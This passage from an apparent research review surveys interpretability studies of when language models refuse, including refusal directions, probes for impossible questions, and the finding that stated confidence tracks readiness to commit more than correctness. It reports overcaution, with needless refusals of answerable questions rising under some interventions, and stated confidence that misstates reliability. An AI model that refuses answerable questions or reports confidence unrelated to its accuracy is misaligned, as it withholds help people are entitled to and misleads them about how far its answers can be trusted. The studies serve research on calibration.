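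They traced this choice to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promote refusing acted later, often too weakly to reverse the choice. Moderately amplifying the refusing components cut wrongly answered questions by about a third, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable questions. A higher refusal reward produces the same trade-off in a model that cannot distinguish questions it should answer from those it should refuse.

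A small classifier that read the individual components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own scores at deciding whether to answer, and it cut needless refusals to 12.7%. The models therefore held useful information that their responses did not reflect, so a reward could improve refusals without teaching new facts. However, the study did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so it provides little evidence about cases such as a forgotten birthday.

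*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap with impossible mathematics and programming questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In eleven models of up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction distinguished possible from impossible questions about 94% of the time. It was almost perpendicular to the direction associated with declining harmful requests, so training a model to refuse those requests gives it little help with impossible questions. In the clearest cases, steering along the first direction changed how often responses acknowledged that a question was impossible by 33 to 52 percentage points more than steering in a random direction did.

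Refusal itself looks more similar across causes. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) extracted separate directions for ambiguous questions, invented entities and harmful requests, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant detail. Steering with any one of these directions also affected the other kinds of refusal. Finding a "refusal direction" with a probe therefore does not establish that the model lacks the answer, because the direction may reflect a general tendency to decline.

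### Stated confidence as commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects its chance of being right. Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or reply "I don't know".

The model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later keep or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In pairs of one kept and one withheld answer, the kept answer had the higher stated confidence more often than the right answer did in pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The difference averaged 16 percentage points. It was close to zero when confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

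Stated confidence could predict a model's choice to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it contained only information about correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, for example, its confidence perfectly predicts its choice, however rough that confidence is. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice but no longer predicted correctness. This check assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer.

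Activations in Gemma 4 31B had the same pattern. The probes used activations from immediately after the answer, before the model saw the offer to withhold it. In 94% of cases, one probe separated answers the model would later keep from those it would withhold. Another separated right answers from wrong ones in only 66% of cases. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular, so the model's readiness to commit to an answer gave almost no information about whether the answer was right. Steering along the part of the activations specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

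Kumaran suggests that current training may reward a cautious style without tying it closely to correctness, though the experiments do not identify the cause. A reward like RLCR compares stated confidence with whether the answer was right, so it penalises confidence that reflects only a readiness to commit to an answer. It is unknown whether training with this reward changes the model's activations. The model trained with RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, which is within the 51–77% range that Kumaran found for ordinary models on other questions.

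Agreement between a model's confidence and its refusals is therefore not evidence that it knows the answers it gives. Both may come from the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Developers who withhold answers below a stated confidence would learn more by measuring how often right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

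Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the closest existing comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training each to refuse harmful requests and questions beyond its knowledge. They used a probe to separate questions that called for a knowledge refusal from matched answerable ones, and its accuracy barely changed after fine-tuning. It went from 94.7% to 96.0% for Llama and from 96.2% to 95.6% for Gemma, and stayed at 96.2% for Qwen.

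This is weak evidence that training does not change the model's internal knowledge signals. Son and colleagues kept only questions on which all six models, tuned and untuned, refused or answered as intended. This made the comparison of refusal types cleaner, but it removed the questions on which training had changed the model's behaviour. The unanswerable questions also asked about invented or unsupported things, so the probe could succeed by recognising those without detecting a forgotten fact.

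Du and Hu compared six pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. The direction for impossible questions was nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction both before and after tuning, so ordinary tuning had not aligned them. Neither study used refusal rewards.

A direct test would apply the same probes to a model before and after training with a ternary reward, and to a copy trained with a binary reward. If the probe for right answers was accurate before training and refusals followed it more closely afterwards, the ternary reward would have taught the model to base refusals on a signal it already had. If refusals instead followed the signal for unfamiliar names, even on obscure facts the model knew, the reward would have taught it to use unfamiliarity as a shortcut for deciding when to refuse.
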